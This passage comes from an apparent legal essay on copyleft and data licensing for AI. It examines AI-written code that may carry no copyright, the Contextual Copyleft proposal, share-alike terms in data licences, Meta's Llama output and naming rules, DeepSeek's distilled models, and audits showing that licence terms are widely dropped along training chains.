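Even if version 7 is not derived from the old code, Blanchard may hold copyright in very little of it. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a copyrighted work must have a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register an image, listing his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026, which left the ruling in place but did not make it a national precedent.

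*Thaler* did not settle how much a person must contribute to be the author of work made with a model as a tool. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but he did so too late for the court to consider it. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not currently give a person enough control over the output to be its author. People can own the parts they write themselves, and any creative selection, arrangement or modification of the rest. Blanchard designed, reviewed and tested version 7 but did not write the code by hand, so on the Office's view most of it may belong to nobody.

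*Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) presents this as a dilemma. If the new code is derivative, the MIT licence violates the LGPL, and if a machine created it from scratch, there may be nothing to license. The second possibility did Blanchard little harm, because he wanted people to use the code freely. After Fontana questioned using the MIT licence on code that might have no copyright, Blanchard switched to 0BSD, which has no conditions. chardet's *Changelog* records the change in version 7.3.0, on 24 March, and applies it to every earlier 7.x release.

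A copyleft author would lose much more. If nobody holds copyright in the code, a company can put it in a closed product without permission, and copying it would not show that the company had accepted the GPL as a contract. The volunteers with the 10,000 files would have the same problem if they had let a model write their annotations, because no copyright would support their share-alike term or their ban on surveillance.

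Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, from June 2026, still calls "Copyleft Everything" the safest approach. This is sensible advice for projects that combine human and machine work, because the licence can cover the human parts, which may grow as people edit the code. But a licence cannot create copyright in the machine-written parts. The Conservancy also says that when a programmer has a model change a copyleft project, the changes must stay under the project's licence. That is right for an ordinary patch, which people distribute as part of the existing program, but a rewrite like Blanchard's replaces that program.

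### Who gains from cheap rewriting?

Corbet worries that copyleft's prospects are even worse if a rewrite by a model is enough to remove copyleft conditions. Blanchard accepts that AI makes copyleft harder to enforce, because one maintainer can now do in a few days work that once took a team months.

Meeker doubts that many people will find this worthwhile. Somebody has to maintain the rewritten version and users have to trust it, which is usually more work than complying with the licence. Blanchard avoided the problem of trust because he controlled chardet's name, so existing users received the new code through a routine update. A company that wants a library only for its own closed product does not need outsiders to trust its rewrite either. Models also reduce the work of maintenance. Chardet's changelog attributes most changes up to version 7.6.0, in August 2026, to Claude under Blanchard's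 direction.

At least one project has responded by adopting copyleft. Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's recent computers, announced in November 2026 that it would move all its code to the GPL. According to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), the project said that others had published its code without attribution or used language models to disguise its origin. It said the MIT licence allowed this, which is not quite right, because that licence requires people to keep its notice. The GPL's requirement to share source code will give Asahi a stronger claim against a lightly disguised copy, but it would be no more use than the MIT licence against a rewrite as thorough as chardet's.

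Free-software developers can also use models to rewrite proprietary programs, much as the GNU project rewrote Unix by hand. Their legal position may be better than Blanchard's. A model has probably never trained on a company's secret source code, so a rewrite based on the program's behaviour and manuals would be much closer to a true clean-room rewrite. Willison expects well-funded lawsuits once companies see this as a threat to their closed code.

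Copyleft software is still easier to rewrite than proprietary software, because its authors publish the source, while proprietary companies keep theirs secret and often forbid reverse engineering in their contracts. If machine-written code has no copyright, a free replacement for a proprietary program could not carry enforceable copyleft terms either, and the original company could use the replacement's improvements in a closed product. Easier rewriting may therefore produce a lot more free software, but much of it would lack the conditions that copyleft authors care about.

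## The Contextual Copyleft licence and other data licences that mention models

The licences disputed so far predate the training of large models on other people's work, and they don't mention models. The volunteers could replace their share-alike term with one that states exactly what a company owes them after training on their files. People have been drafting terms like this since at least 2017, but they disagree about the aim. Some want the licence's conditions to apply to the model as well as the data, while others deliberately free the model from every condition.

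### A copyleft licence that covers models

*The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (2025), by Grant Shanklin, Emmie Hine, Claudio Novelli, Tyler Schroder and Luciano Floridi, is a proposal from Yale University's Digital Ethics Center for a Contextual Copyleft AI (CCAI) licence for open-source code. The licence treats any generative model trained on the code as a derivative work, so copyleft extends to the model. The model's developer would have to disclose its architecture and training data publicly, according to Open Source For You's *Yale Researchers Propose Open Source Rules For Generative AI*.

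On that description, training triggers the duty, whereas the GPL's duties begin only when someone passes on a copy. A company that kept its weights private and sold access to the model would have to disclose as much as one that published them. Read literally, the licence would also require a company that trained on one CCAI program and a million other works to publish all of them, even though the programmers don't own those other works and the company would have no right to publish many of them.

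The paper and its 2026 journal version, *The case for contextual copyleft*, evaluate the licence in three parts: whether current copyright law would support it, whether the policy reasons for copyleft in software also apply to AI, and how the combined benefits compare with the risks.

The DropTimes' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility* reports the conclusion that the Contextual Copyleft licence (CCAI) works only if training on protected code is not fair use. After *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *Ross*, CCAI would be strongest in the United States against a company that trained on a code library to sell a replacement for it. In the EU, the programmers would also have to opt out of text and data mining, and in Japan even an opt-out would not help.

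If training does need permission, the programmers don't have to prove that the model is a derivative work. They can allow others to copy their code for training on the condition that the resulting model is published. An American court might still ask whether a duty to publish is closely enough tied to copying. A developer that never intended to meet the condition would have had no permission for its training copies. But the infringement would then be the making of those copies, and it is much less clear that copyright law would let a court act against a finished model that contained none of the code.

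Shanklin and colleagues argue that the licence would give programmers more control, encourage open-source AI and discourage "openwashing", which is marketing a model as open when much of it is closed. I find the claim about control more convincing than the claim that the licence would encourage open-source AI, which assumes that developers want the code enough to accept the terms.

The Contextual Copyleft paper concludes that the licence needs regulation alongside it, since anyone can misuse an open model directly. The volunteers would face this problem acutely, because a licence that forced the company to publish its weights would also make the model available to any police force that wanted it for surveillance.

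inno3's *An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses* objects that CCAI may cover more than the licensed software, contrary to the principle that an open-source licence must not restrict independent works. inno3 proposes a narrower note that copyright holders can attach to an existing copyleft licence. The note covers a model that someone ships as a working part of a program, like ChessBase's neural network. The distributor would have to supply the weights, the architecture, the training code and, if it could not share the training data, a detailed description of them. This has a firmer legal basis than CCAI because the model is part of the licensed program. For the same reason, it does nothing for programmers whose code a company has only trained on.

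Even full disclosure might not let anyone check compliance. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* explains that a model also depends on the random numbers, software versions and hardware used in training, so retraining with the same code and data may produce different weights. The paper proposes requiring developers to make their models exactly reproducible. That would make undisclosed training data easier to detect, but few volunteers could afford to retrain a large model to check for it.

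### How existing data licences treat models

The share-alike term in CC BY-SA 4.0 applies to "Adapted Material", which means material that is based on the licensed work and modifies it "in a manner requiring permission" under copyright or similar rights. A model that has only learned from the licensed work does not meet that definition.

Creative Commons advises developers to use the same licence if they publicly share models or outputs that are "based on ShareAlike content". That phrase is looser than the licence's own definition, and guidance cannot extend a licence. Creative Commons' more cautious *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* explains that copyright often permits training, so the licence conditions have limited application. The two statements are compatible if the advice applies only where copyright requires permission.

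The Open Database License (ODbL), which covers OpenStreetMap's data, distinguishes Derivative Databases from Produced Works. A Derivative Database is an altered version of the database, and anyone who uses it publicly must keep it under the ODbL. A Produced Work is something like an image or text made using the database's contents, such as a printed map. Its maker can choose the licence but must add a notice that identifies the database.

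A model is probably a Produced Work, because the ODbL defines a database as a collection of individually accessible items, and a model's weights don't fit that definition. The share-alike term would therefore not cover the model. But anyone who publicly uses a Produced Work made from a Derivative Database must offer people the altered database or a record of the changes. A company that corrected the volunteers' annotations before training might therefore have to share its corrections, though not its weights. inno3 suggests that the ODbL could cover the model itself, which is most plausible if the model has memorised a substantial part of the database.

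The Linux Foundation's *Community Data License Agreement* (2017) takes the opposite approach to CCAI. Both its permissive and share-alike versions let users freely use and publish "Results", meaning whatever they obtain by analysing the data computationally. Section 3.5 of the share-alike version, in SPDX's *Community Data License Agreement Sharing 1.0*, imposes "no obligations or restrictions" on using or publishing Results. A company can therefore train on the data and sell the model on any terms, as long as it shares the data themselves under the agreement. Section 3.1 of the permissive version's 2021 revision, in SPDX's *Community Data License Agreement Permissive 2.0*, keeps the exemption.

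The exemption is limited because the 2017 definition of Results allows them to contain no more than a trivial amount of the data. A model that had memorised a large part of the dataset would not qualify, so a company that published it might have to follow the share-alike terms. This limit is sensible because it lets developers keep what they learn from the data but stops them from using a model to pass on the data without the licence.

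#### Restrictions on purpose

The share-alike version of the Community Data License Agreement also forbids added limits on the "field of endeavor", so the volunteers could not combine it with their ban on surveillance. Creative Commons licences would not give them such a ban either, because commercial use is the only purpose that any of the standard licences restricts. In 2019, according to ERCIM News, IBM researchers used more than a million Flickr photographs under Creative Commons licences to assemble a more varied set of faces for facial recognition research, and some of the photographers objected.

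Chandrasekhar's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* describes several other licences that go further. The Montreal licence lets a publisher decide separately whether people may use the data for benchmarking, research or internal purposes, and whether they may commercialise the model or its outputs. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) forbid uses such as military applications and require everyone who passes the material on to repeat the restrictions.

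The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research group, used similar terms for Dolma, a three-trillion-token dataset it released in 2023. Users had to report what they built from it and agree not to use it for purposes such as military surveillance. The licence also provided for a public register of violators, which would suit volunteers because it requires no lawsuit. But the institute later moved Dolma to a more permissive licence after what Chandrasekhar calls community pushback. If a well-known institute could not persuade researchers to accept such terms, a small volunteer group will find it harder.

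A University of Pretoria licence for African-language datasets instead requires licensees in richer countries to give something back, such as money, partnerships or know-how. An American court would probably find this requirement easier to enforce as a condition than a ban on surveillance, because it resembles payment, for which Callahan allowed a likely exception.

The table compares the main licences. Their conditions do not apply where fair use or another exception permits the act, unless a contract binds the user.

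| Licence | Training | Model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual Copyleft | Triggers the duties | Covered, as a claimed derivative work | Covered if it adapts the code |
| CC BY-SA 4.0 | Permitted, with no duty until someone shares the material | Covered if it contains protected expression and the developer shares it | Covered if it contains protected expression and someone shares it |
| ODbL | Permitted | Probably needs only a notice, though the developer may owe its changes to the data | Probably needs a notice at most |
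| Community Data License Agreement, Sharing 1.0 | Permitted | Free, unless it contains more than a trivial amount of the data | Free, with the same limit |
| Montreal | Limited to the purposes the publisher allows | Publisher can forbid commercial use | Publisher can forbid commercial use |

### Share-alike from dataset to output

*Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (Szkalej and Senftleben, 2024), the University of Amsterdam study that found Creative Commons' definitions a poor fit for models, also analyses each stage of training under EU law. It concludes that CC BY-SA applies most strongly to the dataset. A company that publishes a training set containing the volunteers' files is sharing those files, so it must pass on their licence. It makes little difference whether cleaning and annotating the files creates Adapted Material or only a technical modification,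 because the original terms apply either way.

The paper adds that a dataset publisher that drops the licence may also create legal problems for companies that later train on the dataset. The text and data mining exceptions require lawful access, which a company may not have if the licence was wrongly removed from the files. The volunteers would then have a claim against a company that had never visited their website. But the argument is somewhat circular, since it lets a licence's terms take away a freedom that the exception is meant to provide.

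Unless the volunteers opt out, CC BY-SA does not restrict a company that relies on the Article 4 copyright exception for training. Under section 2(a)(2), the licence's terms do not apply where a copyright exception covers the use.

The same clause appears in Creative Commons' non-commercial licences, and it may make their ban on commercial use useless against AI companies, because Article 4 covers commercial mining too. Szkalej and Senftleben are hesitant to treat the ban as an opt-out. If users can ignore the licence's terms wherever an exception applies, they can arguably ignore an opt-out written into those terms.

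The authors think the link with the licence is broken in most cases once training has finished, because the weights usually contain no protected expression. They make an exception for memorised works and suggest that a judge might require the developer to prove that its model contains none. They were writing in June 2024, and *GEMA v. OpenAI* has since made that exception more important.

The licence also does not bind outputs that contain only ideas or a style. If an output contains the volunteers' expression, the mining exceptions do not cover it, and anyone who shares it must follow the share-alike term unless another exception applies, such as the one for parody. Szkalej and Senftleben thought the company running the model might share responsibility with the user. The Munich court has since held OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's outputs.

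The paper suggests extending share-alike through a new licence that would apply whenever someone trains on the material, whether or not the result is an adaptation. The volunteers would opt out under Article 4 and then permit training on two conditions. The company would have to release the model under share-alike terms and require everyone who received the model to accept those terms too. Recipients would then have to bind their own users, for example by blocking prompts until a user agreed to share the outputs under share-alike terms.

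This approach has a stronger legal basis than CCAI's claim that the model is a derivative work, because the company's duties come from a contract it accepted in return for permission to train. But it is more cumbersome, and it works only where training needs permission.

### Can better drafting solve the problem?

No licence wording can override fair use or the EU's research exception, but a new licence can avoid giving away rights that copyright would otherwise reserve. CC BY-SA lets people copy the material for any purpose, so *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) considers generative AI systems expressly licensed to train on Creative Commons material unless another term restricts this. Adding an opt-out to CC BY-SA would therefore gain the volunteers little unless they also narrowed the permission to copy.

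*Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) suggests a "no train" option for Creative Commons licences, but doubts that authors could enforce it while developers keep their training data secret. The same doubt applies to every licence in this section, because volunteers who can't tell that a company used their files can't enforce the terms against it.

#### Facts and short extracts

A copyright licence cannot restrict facts, and much of what a model learns from annotated files is factual. European law gives licensors slightly more protection. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an 11-word extract can be protected if it reflects the author's creative choices, and that two seconds of a sound recording can also be protected. A separate EU right protects substantial investment in collecting data, even when the individual items are facts. But that right belongs only to makers based in the EU, and Article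 4 also allows mining of protected databases.

Microsoft (2021) said it offered one of its data-sharing documents as an agreement instead of a licence because a contract can cover facts directly. Rights in data vary from country to country, so in some places there may be no rights to license.

#### People who never agreed

Szkalej and Senftleben's chain of contracts depends on everyone along it complying. Suppose the company in the volunteers' case accepts the new licence and makes its customer promise to share outputs under the same terms. The customer publishes some outputs with the right notice, but the rival collects them and ignores the notice. Szkalej and Senftleben acknowledge that it is unclear how anyone could enforce the term at that point unless the outputs contain the volunteers' expression.

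Before the chain of licence terms broke, the company would still have to publish its model, and the volunteers could sue if it did not. They might also sue if it failed to pass the terms on to its customers.

Contracts already control much of what people learn from AI systems. The *Texas Law Review* essay *Shadow Derivatives* argues that the terms of AI services create assets that function like intellectual property without being derivative works under copyright law. A company that sells access to a model can cut off a customer who breaks its terms, but the volunteers give up that power when they publish their files for anyone to download.

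#### Copyright misuse

Overly broad licence terms can also prevent an author from enforcing the rights they do have. Under the American doctrine of copyright misuse, courts will not enforce a copyright while its owner is using it to control something outside its scope. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a company's standard licence forbade customers to develop competing software for 99 years. A federal appeals court rejected the company's copyright claim because of that term, even though the defendants had copied its program and had never agreed to the term.

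A developer could argue that CCAI is similar, since it uses the copyright in one program to require disclosure of a model and a dataset that the programmer does not own. The programmer's best reply is that copyleft doesn't stop anyone from competing. In *Apple v. Psystar* (2011), the Ninth Circuit let Apple restrict its operating system to its own computers, partly because the restriction did not prevent others from developing rival software. On that reasoning, a duty to publish a model would probably survive a misuse defence, while a ban on training competing models would be much riskier. A finding of misuse would stop the volunteers from enforcing even their ordinary share-alike term until they had dropped the offending term.

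### Leaving the data out

Developers who dislike a licence can train on something else. Szkalej and Senftleben say their strategy depends on how attractive the licensed material is compared with the alternatives, and most datasets have many alternatives. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) advises developers to be wary of strong copyleft data because they may have to share more than they want to or legally can. Uncertainty about a licence can therefore lead a cautious developer to avoid the data.

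Some developers already select data this way. In 2022 the BigCode project released The Stack, a large collection of source code for training that included only permissively licensed code and left out programs under the GPL. Common Pile, a 2025 collection of openly licensed text, includes CC BY-SA material but excludes works under non-commercial licences. Its creators trained two models on it, each with seven billion parameters, that performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. Developers can evidently build useful small models without restricted data, though those competing with the largest companies would find it harder.

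If CC BY-SA clearly required developers to publish their models, many would probably drop the material from their training data, as Sado fears they would drop GPL code. The volunteers might be content if their ban on surveillance had the same effect, because its purpose is to keep their files out of surveillance systems. But a company that left the files out could still build a surveillance system with other data.

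Publishers have more bargaining power when their data are hard to replace. A developer might accept unusual terms to get expert annotations of rare diseases or recordings in a language with few speakers, but almost certainly would not for another 10,000 ordinary files.

### Missing and incorrect licences

Developers can comply with a licence, or avoid it, only if they know which licence applies. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70 per cent of them, and that more than half of the licences the sites did list were wrong. The errors often made a dataset's licence look more permissive than its creators had intended.

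Selecting files by licence does not solve the problem either. inno3 cites a 2024 study of code datasets by Katzy and colleagues, who examined 171 million comments at the top of source files and found strong copyleft licences in about 16 million, or 9 per cent. Every dataset they checked had inconsistencies, even though its creators had selected code by project licence. Programmers often copy a GPL file into a project with a permissive licence, and a filter that checks only the project's licence will miss it.

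Restrictions also disappear after training. In 2025 Jewitt and colleagues traced licences from datasets and models on the hosting site Hugging Face into software projects on GitHub. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers removed restrictive terms by releasing their work under a permissive licence. Some may have been entitled to do so, for the reasons the courts have given about models and derivative works. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) still describes ambiguous licences and missing attribution as widespread in training datasets.

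Mislabelling weakens a contract claim more than a copyright claim. In the United States, a company that copies a file in reliance on a false MIT label can still be liable for infringement, although a court may reduce the damages. But a company that saw only the false label can hardly have agreed to the real terms. Licences that rely on contract to control models are therefore especially vulnerable to the labelling errors that these audits found. The volunteers can reduce the risk by putting their terms inside every file, although a developer may remove the terms before anyone reads them.

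## The Llama licence: conditions that pass from one model's outputs to the next model

A developer who dislikes the volunteers' terms can have a model write the training data instead, but that data may come with terms set by whoever built the model. Meta's licences for its Llama models are the best-known example among models that anyone can download. Meta first banned people from training other language models on Llama's outputs, then allowed it if the new model's name began with "Llama".

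### What Meta's terms require

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, from July 2023, forbade using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", apart from Llama 2 and its derivatives. Meta kept this ban for Llama 3 and added a naming rule for models that developers built or trained with Llama 3 itself. Three months later, Meta dropped the ban for Llama 3.1 and extended the naming rule to models trained on Llama's outputs, as *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows.

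| Release | May outputs train other models? | Naming rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Not other large language models | None |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | Not other large language models | For models made with Llama 3 itself |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 (July 2024 to April 2025) | Yes | Also for models trained on outputs |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Yes | None |

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of a developer who uses Llama 3.1 to generate a dataset, trains a new model on it and calls the result "Llama Xxxx". The developer need not display "Built with Llama", because the new model might not contain any part of Llama. The FAQ also describes the old ban as covering every kind of AI model, although the licence mentioned only large language models. Differences between a help page and a licence can lead to disputes in court, as happened with the GPL's FAQ in *Vizio*.

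The naming rule requires very little, but it reaches further than Meta's acceptable use policy. Llama users must follow that policy, which forbids purposes such as operating critical infrastructure. However, Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) applies the policy to use of the "Llama Materials", a term that covers the model and its documentation but not its outputs. A developer could therefore train a new model on Llama's outputs and sell it to a company that runs a power grid. The developer would have to follow the naming rule, but the use policy would not cover the new model, unless generating the data was itself a forbidden use. The volunteers would need their ban on surveillance to cover models trained on outputs in this way.

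By contrast, one restriction in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* limits the permission itself, in Callahan's terms. For models that handle images as well as text, the licence's rights "are not being granted" to people domiciled in the European Union or companies based mainly there. Ignoring this restriction could therefore infringe copyright, if copyright protects the weights.

Meta also uses the licence to discourage lawsuits over its own training data. Anyone who sues on the grounds that Llama or its outputs infringe their rights loses permission to use Llama. If the volunteers had built a tool on Llama, they would have to weigh that loss before suing Meta over their files.

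Meta dropped all these terms for Muse Glimmer, which it released under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) describes the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese rivals. Meta evidently thought that a model without these conditions would attract more users. The older Llama models remain under their own licences.

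### What DeepSeek did with Llama's terms

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that it had trained further on 800,000 samples prepared with its own larger model, R1. This should be an easy case for Meta, because DeepSeek distributed a modified copy of Llama's weights, not just a model trained on Llama's outputs. The licence required DeepSeek to supply a copy of Meta's agreement and a "Notice" file, display "Built with Llama", and begin the model's name with "Llama".

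The model's name starts with "DeepSeek". In February 2025, DeepSeek's page for the model on Hugging Face carried an MIT licence tag. The licence file there was about one kilobyte, which fits the MIT licence but is far too short for Meta's agreement, and the file list showed no "Notice" file. DeepSeek did disclose where the model came from. Its description, reproduced in DeepInfra's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B*, mentions the Llama 3.3 licence but also places the weights under the MIT licence and allows others to distil them.

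Chae and colleagues consider DeepSeek's distilled models subject to both the MIT licence and the original model's terms. That seems right, because DeepSeek can license its own changes as it likes but cannot grant permissions that Meta withheld. A user who reads only the MIT tag would not learn about the original model's terms.

Companies that used DeepSeek's models treated Meta's licence terms differently. NVIDIA hosts a smaller one, lists Meta's Llama 3.1 licence beside the MIT licence and displays "Built with Llama". Perplexity trained the 70-billion-parameter version further to make *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*. That model is two steps removed from Meta's and still has "Llama" in its name, but its licence tag lists only MIT.

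The training dataset SmolTalk is a more direct test of the rule on outputs. It includes 400,000 samples generated with Llama 3.1, according to Hugging Face's *smoltalk*. The dataset's creators used it to build the SmolLM2-Instruct models, according to AlphaNeural's copy of the dataset description. Under the licence's wording, those models' names should begin with "Llama" unless Meta agreed otherwise.

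Other dataset makers do pass the terms on. In one collection hosted by Hugging Face, a sample written by Llama 3.1 carries the label "subject to Llama 3.1 terms". The label gives later users notice of the terms but does not make them parties to Meta's agreement.

### Why these duties rest on contract

Companies that keep their models' weights private have stricter terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models. OpenAI assigns customers whatever rights it has in the outputs but still restricts their use. Anthropic's ban extends to competing products in general. These bans are narrower than Llama 2's in one respect, because Llama 2's covered every other large language model. A hospital that trained a small model to sort its letters would have broken Llama 2's terms but would hardly be competing with OpenAI.

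Companies that keep their models private can also do more to enforce their terms than Meta can, because they run the models themselves and can look for suspicious traffic and close accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said this broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, and it announced better detection and tighter access controls, but no lawsuit. Meta acknowledges that it cannot see what people generate with a downloaded model unless they publish it or send it to Meta.

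All these companies rely on contract because copyright may not protect a model's outputs. They may therefore have no claim against someone like the rival in the volunteers' case, who finds a customer's outputs online and has not agreed to any terms. Under its own terms, Meta's licence does not bind the rival, because people accept it by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing part of the Llama Materials, which do not include outputs.

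Even a developer who accepted the licence faces limited legal risk. If Meta terminates the licence for a breach, the developer must delete the Llama Materials. The termination clause does not mention outputs already generated or models trained on them. Meta could still sue for damages, but it would have to show what it lost because a model had the wrong name.

### Courts and data that the claimant does not own

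Websites that host other people's posts have a similar problem. X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data, a company that collects public web pages and sells the data. X's terms forbid this, but users keep the copyright in their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence. In May 2024 Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, dismissed the case. He held that copyright law displaced X's claims over the copying and sale of posts, because X was trying to control copying of works it did not own. Its terms could have blocked copying that users would welcome or that fair use allows. He later let X pursue narrower claims that the scraping had impaired its servers.

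Alsup asked whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct the aims of copyright law, instead of applying the usual test of looking for an "extra element". It therefore wasn't enough for X to point to an agreement. In January 2024 another federal judge in San Francisco, Edward Chen, had rejected a contract claim by Meta against Bright Data on the simpler ground that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not prohibit collecting public pages while logged out.

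Reddit is trying a similar claim against an AI developer. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic had trained on users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms, and that its bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Reddit's claims included breach of contract, unjust enrichment and interference with its property, but not copyright infringement, since its users own what they write. Anthropic moved the case to federal court the next month, arguing that these were really copyright claims, and Reddit asked the court to send it back. That dispute was about which court should hear the case, not whether Reddit's terms bound Anthropic.

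A company that sells access to a model is in much the same position as X when it tries to stop strangers from copying published outputs. If copyright leaves those outputs free to use, a private ban on copying them conflicts with that freedom even more clearly than X's did. The company has a better case against its own customers, because they opened accounts and accepted the terms, and because a promise not to build a competing model restricts more than copying. A court that followed Alsup could still object that the promise gives the company control over material that Congress left unprotected.

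The volunteers have one advantage over X. They own the copyright in their annotations, so judges would have less reason to think they were claiming other people's rights. But this helps them against the rival only if some of their wording still appears in the outputs.

### How often developers pass licence terms on

The treatment of Llama's terms fits a wider pattern. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined licences for about 365,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 136,000 software projects. They linked datasets to models through tags on Hugging Face. To link models to software, they searched GitHub for Python code that mentioned popular models, then checked that the code ran them.

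By their count, 17.5 per cent of the links from datasets to models broke the dataset's licence, about half the 35.5 per cent for links from models to software. When a model had a licence written for AI, only 0.4 per cent of the software projects linked to it kept a licence of that kind. Replacing such a licence with a permissive one accounted for 85 per cent of the breaches they counted between models and software.

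These rates depend on what counts as a breach. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two older tables of licence compatibility, the 35.5 per cent fell to 3.2 and 1.1 per cent. They reasonably object that the older tables omit terms found only in AI licences. But they assume that software must include the model's licence whenever it runs the model, and many of the projects probably contain only code that downloads the weights from Hugging Face. Since version 3.1, Meta has required a copy of its agreement to accompany products that *contain* Llama, whereas the Llama 3 licence required this for products that *use* it. The true rate is therefore probably between the low and high figures.

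The figure for datasets has a similar weakness. More than a third of the breaches counted at that step were models with permissive licences trained on share-alike data. If share-alike terms don't apply to a model merely because it was trained on such data, as Szkalej and Senftleben concluded for most models, many of these cases were not breaches.

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) later studied chains of models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*. More than half of the 317,133 language models they examined on Hugging Face stated no licence, so they trained a classifier to infer the missing licences from each model's configuration file and tags. This more than doubled the number of licence chains they could trace, but the share of incompatible licence patterns rose only from 34.8 to 36.8 per cent. The most common problem was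 a model under a non-commercial licence whose successor allowed commercial use.

The first percentage is more useful than the second, because the classifier predicted the right licence only about 74 per cent of the time. And if a publisher states no licence, a developer who copies the weights has no licence to rely on, whatever the classifier predicts.

Developers often fail to meet even the simplest conditions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 models and datasets that 15 major organisations had labelled with permissive licences. Only seven included both the licence text and a copyright notice, and none of Meta's 133 did. A developer who leaves these out of their own work breaks no licence, but later users then lack the notices they are supposed to pass on.

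Restrictions on what a model may be used for are rarer. In January 2026, Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found a stated licence for 85 per cent but a use policy for only 21 per cent. Alibaba had published a usage policy for its Qwen models but did not mention it in the models' descriptions or licences. The researchers also found that developers seldom disclosed in any standard way whether they had trained on another model's outputs.

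### Presuming that later models are tainted

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, propose a way to deal with missing records. They worry that a developer could train one model on copyrighted works, filter its outputs and train a second model on them. The second model would benefit from the works, but their owners might find nothing recognisable in it. The proposal borrows the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine from American criminal procedure, under which courts exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search.

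It would work in four steps:

1. A court rules that the training of the first model infringed copyright and that neither fair use nor any other defence excused it.
2. The claimant offers initial evidence that a later model is "principally derived" from the first. It might have started from the first model's weights, or a material part of its training data might be the first model's outputs.
3. The court presumes that the later model is tainted, and its developer has to prove otherwise.
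4. If the developer fails, the court chooses a remedy. It could disable part of the model, delay its use or award royalties. It would order destruction only in exceptional cases.

A developer could rebut the presumption by producing records that show the model has an independent and lawful training history, or by removing the taint. To remove it, the developer could retrain from scratch on clean data or make the model "unlearn" what it took from the first model. Independent experts would have to verify the unlearning.

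Shifting the burden of proof to the developer has some appeal, because the developer knows where its training data came from and the claimant usually does not. American patent law does something similar when a patent owner cannot discover how a rival made a product, but the rival escapes liability if it proves that it did not use the patented process. Under this proposal, a developer could show that its model contains none of the claimant's expression and still lose, because the test is what the model was derived from. Mukherjee and Chang call the proposal a rule of evidence, but it would make developers liable for something that copyright law currently allows. They acknowledge that the law does not generally condemn a non-infringing product because of an unlawful step in making it.

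The law professor Mark Lemley has suggested limiting that kind of reasoning in intellectual property by considering the infringer's state of mind, how easily the owner could detect the infringement, and how much the final product added of its own. Mukherjee and Chang think courts could not apply these factors to a long chain of models. They may be right, but without the third factor, a ruling about a few books could put every model built largely from the first one in legal doubt, however much its developers had added. The flexible remedies would reduce the harm but not remove the legal risk.

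The first step is also difficult. The rival in the volunteers' case would have had no part in the lawsuit over the first company's model. A judgment generally binds only the parties and those closely connected with them, so the rival could argue fair use again. Companies could also avoid a judgment by settling, as Anthropic did in *Bartz*. The court in *Ross* did make the required kind of ruling, but Ross had already closed its platform.

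Small developers would find the presumption hardest to rebut. The audits suggest that many do not record a licence, let alone a complete training history. Tests for unlearning are sometimes wrong, so Mukherjee and Chang would not let them decide a case alone. A developer without good records might have to retrain from scratch.

The proposal would help the volunteers only if the first company had infringed copyright. A breach of contract would not be enough, and neither would training that fair use allowed. If the volunteers won, they might get royalties or an order against the rival's model. But the presumption would not make the rival a party to their licence, so the rival would still have no duty to share its model on their terms or keep it out of surveillance systems.

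## Music licensing deals and FTC deletion orders: data conditions that changed models

The rival in the volunteers' case could collect the first company's outputs because a customer had published them. Record companies have tried to prevent this kind of collection by limiting what people can take out of a music generator. In late 2025 Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group settled lawsuits against Udio and Suno, whose models turn written prompts into songs, on terms that covered training data, outputs and models already in use. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has gone further in a few cases by making companies delete models built on wrongly obtained data. Neither the labels nor the FTC relied on a public data licence.

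### What Udio and Suno promised

The three major record companies, Universal, Warner and Sony, sued Udio and Suno in June 2024 for copying their recordings to train models. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. In the joint announcement, Universal Music Group (2025) promised a subscription service in 2026, with a new model trained on authorised and licensed music. Until then, Udio would keep its existing product running but confine users' songs to a "walled garden" and add filtering and fingerprinting, which recognises recordings from their sound.

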